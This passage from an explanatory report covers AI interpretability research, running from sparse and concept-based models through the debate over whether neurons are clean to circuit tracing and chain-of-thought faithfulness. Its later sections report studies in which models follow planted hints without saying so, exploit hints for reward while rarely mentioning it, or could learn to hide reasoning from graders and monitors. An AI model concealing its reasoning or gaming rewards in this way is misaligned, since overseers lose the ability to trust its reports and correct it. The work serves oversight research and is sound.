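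*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. But explaining a decision that uses thousands of these weights still takes more than explaining each one.

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to read an ordinary one. They trained it alongside the ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal numbers. When they changed the number that represents the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to predict the other mark. They call this result preliminary.

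### Steerling-8B and its named concepts

The company Guide Labs returned to named concepts, but on a far larger scale. In February 2026, it released Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it works. Unlike most language models, it fills in blocks of missing tokens instead of always predicting the next one. Just before it chooses a token, it rebuilds its internal state as a sum of three parts, so the score for each possible token is also a sum:

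score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes a model with about 33,000 named concepts and 100,000 unnamed ones that it learned without labels. If the model gives the word "court" a score of 6, for example, 3 points might come from named concepts such as "litigation", 2 from unnamed ones and 1 from whatever the concepts don't cover. This breakdown is exact because the model's last step only adds up these contributions.

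Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for about 88% of the scores, but that figure includes unnamed concepts. In the example, concepts contribute five of the six points, or 83%, but only half of the score comes from named concepts. Training the model without the remainder would automatically raise the figure to 100%, but the researchers kept the remainder because the model performed worse without it.

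The breakdown also begins very late in the computation, so it shows that "litigation" added to the score for "court", but not how the rest of the network classified the text as being about litigation. Madsen and colleagues explicitly don't claim that people can understand the entire model. They acknowledge that leakage is possible here too, and give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. To reduce leakage, they often replaced the model's concept scores with the labelled ones during training. A language model later rated how well each named concept's most strongly associated words matched its label, and the average rating was 3.8 out of 5.

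Steerling-8B also identifies the input words that mattered most and retrieves similar training texts. It scores the input words using Integrated Gradients, with a learned "blank" as the baseline. Blanks were common in the model's training, so this baseline has a clearer meaning than an all-black image does. But a word's score still doesn't necessarily show what would happen if the user replaced that word with another. According to the February announcement, the retrieved texts drove the output, but the technical report claims only that they resemble it.

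Guide Labs needed a program to label the concepts in more than a trillion tokens of training text. To measure how the concepts affect performance, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without them and found a small gap that didn't grow with scale. They also used the smaller concept models to forecast that Steerling-8B's prediction loss would be 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. The forecast suggests that developers can plan such models, but it is less direct evidence about the gap at full size.

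Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a web summary of the report, compares Steerling-8B with six ordinary models of similar size on seven benchmarks:

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | About 2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | About 2 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | About 2 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | About 4 | 67.3 |
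| Gemma 1 7B | About 5 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | About 16 | 60.0 |

Steerling-8B's average score is about 11% below that of the other six models. It outperforms two of them, but LLaDA, which had about the same training budget as those two, beats it by ten points. This undercuts the company's claim that Steerling-8B is ahead of models with comparable budgets. Without one test of school mathematics, on which it scored 44.4 and the two models it outperforms scored 13.1 and 17.4, it would trail both by one or two points. These results are respectable for a model trained with less computing power, but all six rivals are well behind the best models of 2026.

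### An outside test of Steerling-8B

If a named concept really influences an output, changing the concept should change the output in the way its name suggests. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) gives examples in which suppressing concepts steers the model away from harmful text, such as instructions for making explosives. But Madsen and colleagues report that a version of the model from late in the main training run didn't respond reliably to such changes. They attribute this partly to the absence of such changes during training.

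*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the released model could recognise patients who needed urgent attention in medical triage. In one set of cases written by a doctor, it recognised 47 emergencies and missed 85. The researchers found the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of emergency and changed their scores. Setting the scores to zero corrected 17 of the 85 misses but made 25 of the 47 correct answers wrong. Doing the same to randomly chosen concepts corrected 26 misses and spoiled 29 correct answers, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Setting each score to a high value taken from emergencies the model had recognised did only slightly better than setting it to zero, correcting 19 and spoiling 24.

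If the concepts meant what their names suggest, turning them down should have made the model miss more emergencies, and random concepts shouldn't have worked just as well. But the model could barely do the task. Across all 400 cases, it flagged 35% of the emergencies and 30% of the harmless cases, so there may have been little medical judgment for the concepts to control. Basu and colleagues also replaced the concept scores directly, whereas the method in the technical report pushes the model towards or away from a concept in many layers. The test is a reason to doubt that people can correct the model by editing its concepts, but it doesn't show whether the breakdown is faithful on tasks the model does well.

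### Readability, cost and scale

| Design | What people can read | Main cost | Largest demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | The chain of rules behind a conclusion, though often not the reason for a rule | Experts have to supply and maintain the rules | About 500 rules in MYCIN and tens of millions of facts and rules in Cyc |
| Small learned models | The whole model | Little or no accuracy in some cases, but unsuitable for raw images and text | A few rules, or two facts per person, for about 7,000 defendants |
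| Concept bottlenecks for images | Scores for named concepts, which may carry other information | Concept labels, and lower accuracy if concepts are missing | 112 concepts for 11,788 bird photographs |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Circuits for simple tasks, down to single connections | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |
| Steerling-8B | How named concepts contribute to each token's score, but not how the model arrived at them | Concept labels for over a trillion tokens, and somewhat lower performance | About 8 billion parameters |

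## Finding reasons inside a trained language model

Guide Labs supplied names for part of Steerling-8B's internal state during training. Nearly all language models in use lack such labels, so anyone who wants to explain their decisions has to work out after training what their parts stand for. This would be easiest if each neuron stood for one thing. An engineer could then list the neurons that were active when a network rejected a loan application, look up their meanings, and trace how they led to the rejection.

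Early research on image networks suggested that a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Such neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, are hard to use in an explanation because their activity is ambiguous. In this case, it could indicate either a cat or a car.

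### Five concepts in two neurons

Superposition, in which features overlap, became the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons. Gao and colleagues tried to limit this overlap by giving each neuron few connections. According to the summary on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes research on the insides of networks, *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) used networks small enough for researchers to understand fully how the overlap arose.

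Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example in which two neurons hold five concepts. We can treat the two activations as the coordinates of a point, and each concept as a direction from the centre of a regular pentagon to one of its corners. To check for a concept, the next layer measures how far the point lies in that concept's direction. If only "dog" is active, at strength 1, the reading for "dog" is 1, while its two neighbours read 0.31 and the other two concepts read −0.81, so a threshold of 0.5 correctly identifies "dog".

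The network can make mistakes when two concepts are active together. Suppose "dog" and "heart" are two corners apart, with "apple" between them. Adding their activations gives a point in the direction of "apple". The reading for "apple" is 0.62, while "dog" and "heart" get only 0.19 each, so the network detects "apple" and misses the two concepts that were present. A network can still work well if such mistakes are rare. If each concept occurs in one text in 1,000, independently of the others, any given pair occurs together in only one text in a million.

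*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. The lender's two-neuron network mixed income and payment record in both neurons, but it stored only two features, so the next layer could recover each one exactly. With five features in two neurons, no method can recover every combination.

If superposition is the problem, researchers need to separate the overlapping features. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues started from this hypothesis in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and used sparse autoencoders, the separate networks that Chalmers discussed as a source of concepts. Training penalises a sparse autoencoder for having too many units active at once and for failing to rebuild the original activations from them. In the pentagon example, a successful autoencoder would have five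 units, with the dog unit at 1 and the other four at 0. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* calls the approach dictionary learning and gives "friendship", "screwdrivers" and "Paris" as examples of concepts a model might represent.

### What the dictionaries lost

Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* recalls that optimism was high in 2023, when it seemed that researchers might only have to scale up the method. But a dictionary helps explain a model only if it captures what the model uses. Bushnaq (2024) warned in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that the dictionaries of the time rebuilt activations very badly. He estimated that putting the rebuilt activations back into a single layer usually left the model predicting text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Following a computation from start to finish requires dictionaries in many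 layers, which could make the model's predictions even worse.

Named features give an incomplete explanation of the output. Changing the "Paris" feature might alter the output as its name suggests, but the output also depends on the part of the model's state that the dictionary failed to reconstruct, which has no named features.

Researchers reacted differently to such results. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks and towards practical problems on which they could measure progress. Anthropic continued to work on dictionaries, and its June 2026 *Circuits Updates* includes a new kind of sparse autoencoder.

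Other researchers went back to studying the neurons themselves. Each layer of a transformer contains an attention mechanism and a block of ordinary neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that these neurons were as sparse a set of building blocks as dictionary features, and used them to trace circuits. If that holds generally, researchers can avoid the rebuilding errors altogether, because the neurons are the model's own parts.

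### The cat-and-car neuron, reread

On October 15, 2026, Cammarata, who had helped to discredit neurons, published the most forceful case for them. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that he and much of the field misread the evidence for superposition. By then he worked at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models. He looked again at the pictures that activated the cat-and-car neuron and decided that it was detecting V shapes, since a cat's face and the front of a car both have a pointed outline.

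It is easy to find something that two things have in common, so the V-shape description needs to predict other cases. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, which we wouldn't expect of a detector for cats and cars. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These cases favour the new description, but it doesn't fully replace the old one. An October 30 revision to the essay clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

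Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem polysemantic develop through what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron first learns to detect one thing and then learns to detect related things. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Under superposition, by contrast, meanings share a neuron only because they rarely occur at the same time, so a researcher who knows one can infer almost nothing about the others.

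The difference matters a great deal to someone mapping a network, but less to someone explaining a single decision. If the "do it yourself" neuron was active when a lender's network read an application, an engineer still has to find out whether the neuron was responding to the applicant's trade or to a few letters in her name.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, the image network that contained the cat-and-car neuron. When researchers first studied it, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He kept its size and training data but added newer techniques that help deep layers learn. He reports that 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were then easy to interpret. He also trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, instead of arbitrary mixtures.

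This is good evidence that a network short of neurons doesn't have to combine unrelated things, but weaker evidence about networks that people haven't retrained. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* examined AlexNet, another early image network, and found that explanations based on single neurons were less complete and less interpretable than those based on its main patterns of activity across many neurons. Cammarata could accept that result, since he thinks old designs learned badly in their later layers.

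### Ninety percent of what?

A neuron in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, can have a strongly positive or a strongly negative activation, and Cammarata calls these its two poles. From preliminary audits, he estimates that about 90% of the model's poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

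The estimate depends on how much of a neuron's activity one counts and how broad a "job" may be. For example, when the "Titanic" neuron is strongly active, the text is about the ship, but its weak activations also cover other voyages and steam engines. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, thinks Cammarata's standard is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him and that he called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

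Many readers compared the 90% with a result from 2023, when a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much older model. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi points out that the two figures aren't directly comparable. Cammarata's recheck of GPT-2 XL, described in Hindustan Times, gives a fairer comparison. Using modern AI tools, he judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. Sampling error could move that figure by about four points either way, and a stricter definition of "one meaning" could move it much further. But the model hadn't changed since 2023, so the increase must come from better tools and different standards.

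Better tools mattered in at least some cases. Cammarata found a neuron in a frontier language model that responded to "pr", some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. After he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" in both.

### Silencing and simulating neurons

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), offers stronger evidence because it tests what the neurons do. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. Many of the model's neurons belong to separate blocks called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to only some of the experts.

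They first found that most neurons have little effect on the model's predictions for most tokens. When they silenced the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the experts on each run, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%.

The set of silenced neurons changes from token to token, so this doesn't mean that 92.2% of the neurons are useless. A small average rise in loss can also include large effects on a few tokens. If the loss were 2 per token, measured with natural logarithms, a 2.9% rise would add an average of 0.058. Spread evenly, this would lower the probability of each correct token by about 6%, which few users would notice. But the average would be the same if the loss rose by 5.8 on one token in 100 and didn't change on the rest. The probability of that one correct token would then be about 330 times lower. If the token were "approve"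 or "refuse", the decision would have depended on the weak activations.

Next, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron's activation and which later ones used it, and grouped these patterns of use into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one far more important than the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. This approach suits explanations of decisions better than sorting the texts that activate a neuron, because texts that look unrelated can have the same effect on the output.

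They also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and describe each neuron in ordinary language. Another model then used each description to judge whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. That comparison is easy because a random passage is unlikely to mention the western United States, so a judge could do well with the description "places in the Rocky Mountains" even if the neuron responded only to Colorado. Passages about Utah and Wyoming would be a harder test.

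Even an accuracy of 95% can be misleading for rare events. If a neuron is active in one passage in 1,000, and the judge mislabels 5% of both active and inactive passages, it will flag about 51 passages in every 1,000, but the neuron will be active in only about one of them.

In a more demanding test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's activation at each token. Tigges and colleagues silenced the neuron, replaced its activations with the simulated values, and measured how much of the damage this undid. The simulated values undid 73% of the damage that the best possible simulation could undo. For example, if silencing a neuron raised the loss by 0.10 and the best possible simulation could undo 0.08 of that, the simulated values would undo about 0.058.

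This comes close to the standard of prediction that a complete explanation has to meet, because the description has to be good enough to stand in for the part it describes. But the result covers only strong activations, which people can describe best. It also concerns the damage from silencing one neuron. If researchers replaced every neuron with its simulation, each layer's errors would feed into the next, and the 73% doesn't show how well the model would work.

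A model could also use the agents' descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. This shows that such a description identifies one thing that activates the neuron, though other things may activate it too.

### One name in two unrelated facts

On November 23, 2026, Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic published further evidence in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. The paper suggests that people should have been looking at a neuron's output rather than its input. An active neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the model's running state. Shone and Dunlap used a tool called the J-lens to read this contribution as words.

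One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, promotes the word "John" when the model is asked about password cracking and when it is asked about the Bible. "John" refers to the program John the Ripper in the first case and the author of the fourth Gospel in the second. The neuron looks polysemantic (responsive to unrelated concepts) if judged only by its inputs, and an automated description based on those inputs doesn't mention John.

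Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They measured something different from Cammarata, so their result doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%. A neuron that adds "John" to answers about both computing and scripture counts as clean when judged by its output, but someone who sees only that it was active can't tell whether the subject was computing or scripture.

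They also examined how models recall facts. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Facts are therefore spread across many neurons but can still be interpreted. This partly answers Ramsey and colleagues, who argued that a network that spreads out its information has no identifiable beliefs. The answer is only partial because a set of related concepts isn't the same as a separate state with the content "the fourth Gospel is by John".

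Shone and Dunlap's companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tested whether neurons are useful. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models. Shone and Dunlap also tested methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and concluded that most of them appear to hide the knowledge instead. An outside tester who only asked the model questions could easily have missed this.

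### The number of neurons behind each token

The 2.9% figure came from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the small independent group inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each one, the group worked out how many neurons the model had to keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

In all four families of models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed still rose, because larger models have so many more of them.

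| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

If each of the 286,000 neurons had a ten-word description, reading all the descriptions for a single token would take about 200 hours at 238 words a minute. Most of these neurons probably have little to do with any particular question. Many may handle grammar or spelling, so an explanation of one choice could leave them out. But describing every neuron isn't enough to explain a decision, because someone still has to find the ones that made the difference, and there may be more than a few.

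The group also questions Tigges and colleagues' figure of 7.8%. Tigges and colleagues left their model's "shared expert", which processes every token, untouched. If its neurons are counted, the model kept about 18% of the neurons in use. If all the neurons are ranked together, it needs 12% to stay within the same limit. This corrects the size of the result but doesn't refute it. In two other mixtures of experts, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the way the router had already sorted the tokens, but the group hasn't checked whether this is also true of the model Goodfire tested. The group's study is a first post by little-known researchers and needs the same independent checking as Goodfire's work.

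Nanda's more serious objection is that even if researchers can make sense of some of what each neuron does, it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture. Hindustan Times gives the fanciful example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks, a plan that neither neuron's description would reveal. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs and even more groups of three or more. Cammarata expects the work to get easier as it goes on, because each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. That is plausible for the ordinary workings of a network, but less reassuring about a rare combination that no ordinary text activates.

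The choice of text matters for the same reason. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replies to Goodfire that many researchers took up this work to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A description of a neuron can fit billions of words of ordinary text and still fail on the unusual input that causes the harm, just as 500 ordinary applicants probably wouldn't reveal the lender's rule about one small district.

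### How a model adds 36 and 59

To explain a language model's output, researchers have to identify the neurons or features involved and show how they worked together. The best-known attempt is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers first trained a kind of dictionary, with about 30 million features that imitate what the model's blocks of neurons do. For each prompt, they replaced the neurons with these features and added a correction for the features' errors, so the output stayed the same. They also held the attention mechanism fixed at its values for that prompt. With these parts fixed, one feature's contribution to another is its activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. For example, an activation of 2 and a connection strength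 of 1.5 give a contribution of 3. A program can then draw a graph of the contributions and remove the small ones. People group similar features and try to interpret what is left.

When the model completes "36+59=", the graph shows two main paths. On one, the model estimates the answer using features for numbers near 36 and numbers near 60, and arrives at about 92. On the other, it works out only the last digit. A feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. The two results combine to give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. Nothing in the graph resembles the method taught in schools, which is to write down the 5 and carry the 1.

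Engineers can test this account by replacing the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "5 plus 9". The last digit should become 4 and the answer 94. Errors on the rough path should also often leave the answer wrong by exactly ten. For example, if that path arrived at 89 instead of 92, the model should answer 85, because 85 is closer to 89 than 95 is.

Lindsey and colleagues also found the "6 plus 9" feature active in text with no plus sign, for example when the model was predicting the year a journal volume appeared. This supports the feature's label, because a feature that only recognised the characters "36+59" would not have helped with that prediction.

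The researchers also asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph shows features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model had an internal representation of Texas, and changing only that representation changed the answer in the way its meaning suggests. There was also a direct path from Dallas to Austin that didn't go through Texas, so an explanation that mentions only the Texas representation would be faithful but incomplete.

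### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples in their paper are successes, so readers who judged the method by them would overestimate it. Even the graphs for those examples leave out a good deal.

The corrections leave a gap in the explanation, because they make the output match but nobody knows what they represent. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), the companion paper on the method, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues removed them from a smaller model and replaced the neuron blocks with the features alone. The result predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. The features also form a separate model that imitates the original, so it might reach the same answer in a different way. The experiments on the original model, such as the one with California,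 are therefore stronger evidence than the graphs.

The method also doesn't explain attention. Because it holds attention fixed, a graph can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why the model attended to that word. If a lender's model picked out a sentence about a missed payment from an applicant's letter, the graph could show how that sentence led to a refusal. The applicant may want to know why the model gave so little attention to the next sentence, in which her guarantor promised to repay, but the graph couldn't show that.

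Arora and colleagues' work suggests that tracing neurons instead of features would remove the corrections, but this wouldn't solve the problem with attention. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, predicts that researchers will need different methods to study the blocks of neurons, the running state and the attention mechanism. OpenAI's sparse models have simpler circuits, but nobody has built a sparse model as capable as Claude.

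### States that a model can put into words

Many of the states in these graphs don't obviously correspond to anything in a person's reasons. Someone who adds 36 and 59 may think "it ends in 5", but probably has no thought that corresponds to a feature for numbers around 92. Any states that a model can express in words are better candidates for reasons.

A July 2026 study by Gurnee and colleagues examined verbalizable representations, which are internal states that a model can put into words. A related idea is Claude's "J-space". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Anima, Bicameral*, Anthropic has noted similarities between the J-space and the human global workspace, which in some theories of the mind is where information becomes available to many mental processes at once. The essay also reports that Claude loses the ability to reason across multiple steps without its J-space.

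That result matters because a state could be easy to put into words and still have no effect on what the model does. If removing a set of states destroys multi-step reasoning, those states are part of how the model reasons. But removing them all at once can't show that a particular state caused a particular decision.

### From a mechanism to a reason

The addition graph is a mechanism-level account. It identifies parts, shows what each contributed, and yields predictions that could prove false. The Dallas graph also shows that the model represented Texas as the relevant state and used this to reach its answer. In the terms of Chalmers's proposed log, this graph records two contents and a link between them.

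The graph doesn't show that the model had an aim. It contains features for naming a capital, but the request asked for one, so they may only reflect the prompt. The same paper gives a better example of an aim, from poetry. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model wrote the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In the original line, the model had chosen the earlier words to lead to an ending it had already represented, which is at least a minimal kind of aim.

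The ending of a line of verse is a specific thing to look for, and researchers can recognise it immediately. The aims "avoid defaults" and "earn the most interest" are much harder to tell apart, because they lead to the same decision for most applicants. None of the work on neurons or circuits described here has found an internal state that represents an aim behind thousands of different decisions and shown that changing that state changes the decisions.

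Researchers also sometimes have to push a feature well beyond its normal range before the output changes, and the result may not show what the feature does at its usual strength. The California experiment is convincing because the model gave the one answer that fitted the new state. A change from refusal to approval is weaker evidence, because with only two possible outputs, many disturbances could cause the switch.

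## Asking a model to state its own reasons

Searching a network for its aims is slow and uncertain, but a language model can write about its reasons in plain English. If a lender's model writes "I refused her because she missed two payments", anyone can understand the explanation, though it is hard to find out whether it is true.

When a model explains its reasons in a chain of thought, the explanation comes before the decision and can be one of its causes. An explanation requested afterwards can't have caused the decision. The model generates it in new runs, with the conversation as input, and may just write the kind of explanation people usually give. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 to add 36 and 59, but its circuit doesn't do that.

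An account can also be right without drawing on the model's internal state. A language model's temperature setting controls how randomly the surrounding program picks each word, and a model can sometimes report whether its own temperature is high or low. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) cites research showing that these reports depend on the style of the text the model has just written, not on the setting. A different model that reads the same text can infer the temperature just as well. Similarly, outsiders could guess the explanations that Nisbett and Wilson's students gave.

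### Planting a hint

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied the change test to chains of thought in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The experiment works like this:

1. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, and it answers B.
2. They ask again but add a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. If the model now answers C, they conclude that the hint changed its answer.
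4. They check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. It also reports models that learned during training to exploit such hints for reward mentioned doing so in their chains of thought less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. Five of the kinds were text, and these changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each chain of thought showed that the model had relied on the hint. As a check, Young also ran a keyword search and had a panel of three other language models decide the unclear cases.

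| Model | Acknowledged the hint, by Claude's judgment | By keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9% | 80.2% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9% | 67.4% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 96.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% |
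| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |

These rates are much higher than Anthropic's, but they don't show that models have become more faithful. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 39% in Anthropic's experiment to 74.8% in Young's. Young's possible explanations are that his hints were more explicit, that his judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgment, and that the model itself may have changed. The rate also depends on how acknowledgments are counted. A keyword search counts "the professor says C, but I'll work it out myself" as an acknowledgment, even if the model then follows the professor. This may help explain why Qwen3.5-27B gets 98.9% by one method and 68.3% by the other.

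The acknowledgement rate also varied with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% of those attributed to a professor, and 35.5% of those in which the model was told it had given the same answer before. The 35.5% may be too low, because almost any edit to a question can change an uncertain model's answer. Moving the target answer to the top of the list, without any written hint, produced 186 switches in about 6,000 runs. If 186 of the 650 switches after "you answered this before" were also not caused by the hint, there was no influence to acknowledge in those cases, and the rate for the rest could be as high as 50%.

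A refused loan applicant would probably see only the model's final answer, which is less informative than its chain of thought. Young used a rough keyword count and found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### When a model has to write its working down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives a reason to expect a model's written reasoning to be more faithful on hard tasks. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what lower layers have computed, for the current word or earlier ones. Suppose a model has 60 layers, each able to look up one fact, and is asked to find an employee's manager, then that manager's manager, and so on for 100 steps. Each step depends on the one before, so the model can't finish in a single run through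 its layers. But if it writes down the 50th name, that name enters the bottom layer of the next run, and the model has another 60 layers to work with.

In an ordinary transformer, writing text is the only way to send a result from a high layer back to a low one, so any long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text. Korbak and colleagues add that people can normally understand this text, because models learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do. Further training could change that tendency, since the architecture doesn't require the text to be readable.

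The argument doesn't apply to easy tasks. Copying a professor's answer takes very few steps, so a model can follow a hint without writing about it. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model's need to think out loud and its tendency to do so. The hint experiments largely test the tendency, so the low rates they found don't refute the argument. But many decisions that people want explained also take few steps. The lender's scoring rule needs two multiplications, an addition, a subtraction and a comparison, which a large model could probably do in one run.

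It is also hard to know how many steps a task needs. Adding eight numbers one after another takes seven steps, but a network that adds pairs in parallel needs only three. Even on a hard task, the text may contain only part of the reasoning. A model might need to write out a long calculation of what an applicant can afford, but could favor applicants from the north of the city without writing that down.

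For these reasons, many researchers now aim for monitorability, which is how well a reader of a model's output can predict particular facts about its behaviour. Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, since a chain of thought can leave out a lot and still reveal that a model is about to cheat. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures two parts of it: legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer).

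### Training pressure and reasoning without words

Training can make a chain of thought less faithful to the model's reasons if it rewards how the text looks. Suppose a lender's model writes "she lives in the south, so refuse", and an automated grader penalises the remark. Training could then remove the preference itself or only the remark. Korbak and colleagues warn that the pressure can also be indirect. The same weights produce the chain of thought and the final answer, so rewarding polite answers may also make the chain of thought more polite. Rewarding short chains of thought may teach a model to skip steps that a reader would need.

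Developers can avoid the most direct pressure by hiding the chain of thought from the graders. OpenAI tries to do this, but it reported that automated graders had accidentally seen chains of thought in some of the training for recent models. It presented evidence that this hadn't damaged monitorability, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with its analysis.

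A change of architecture could do more damage, because the model might no longer need to write its reasoning down. Some experimental models feed a list of internal numbers back into the network instead of a word. A word chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a list of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can carry about 65,000 bits, and nobody can simply read it. Another design, the looped transformer, runs the same layers several times before it produces each word. If the 60-layer model looped twice, it could follow the chain of managers for 120 steps without writing anything down.

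Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes the reaction to news that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, used looped transformers. The loops didn't necessarily make Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor, but several AI safety experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people couldn't read the reasoning steps at all.

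### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

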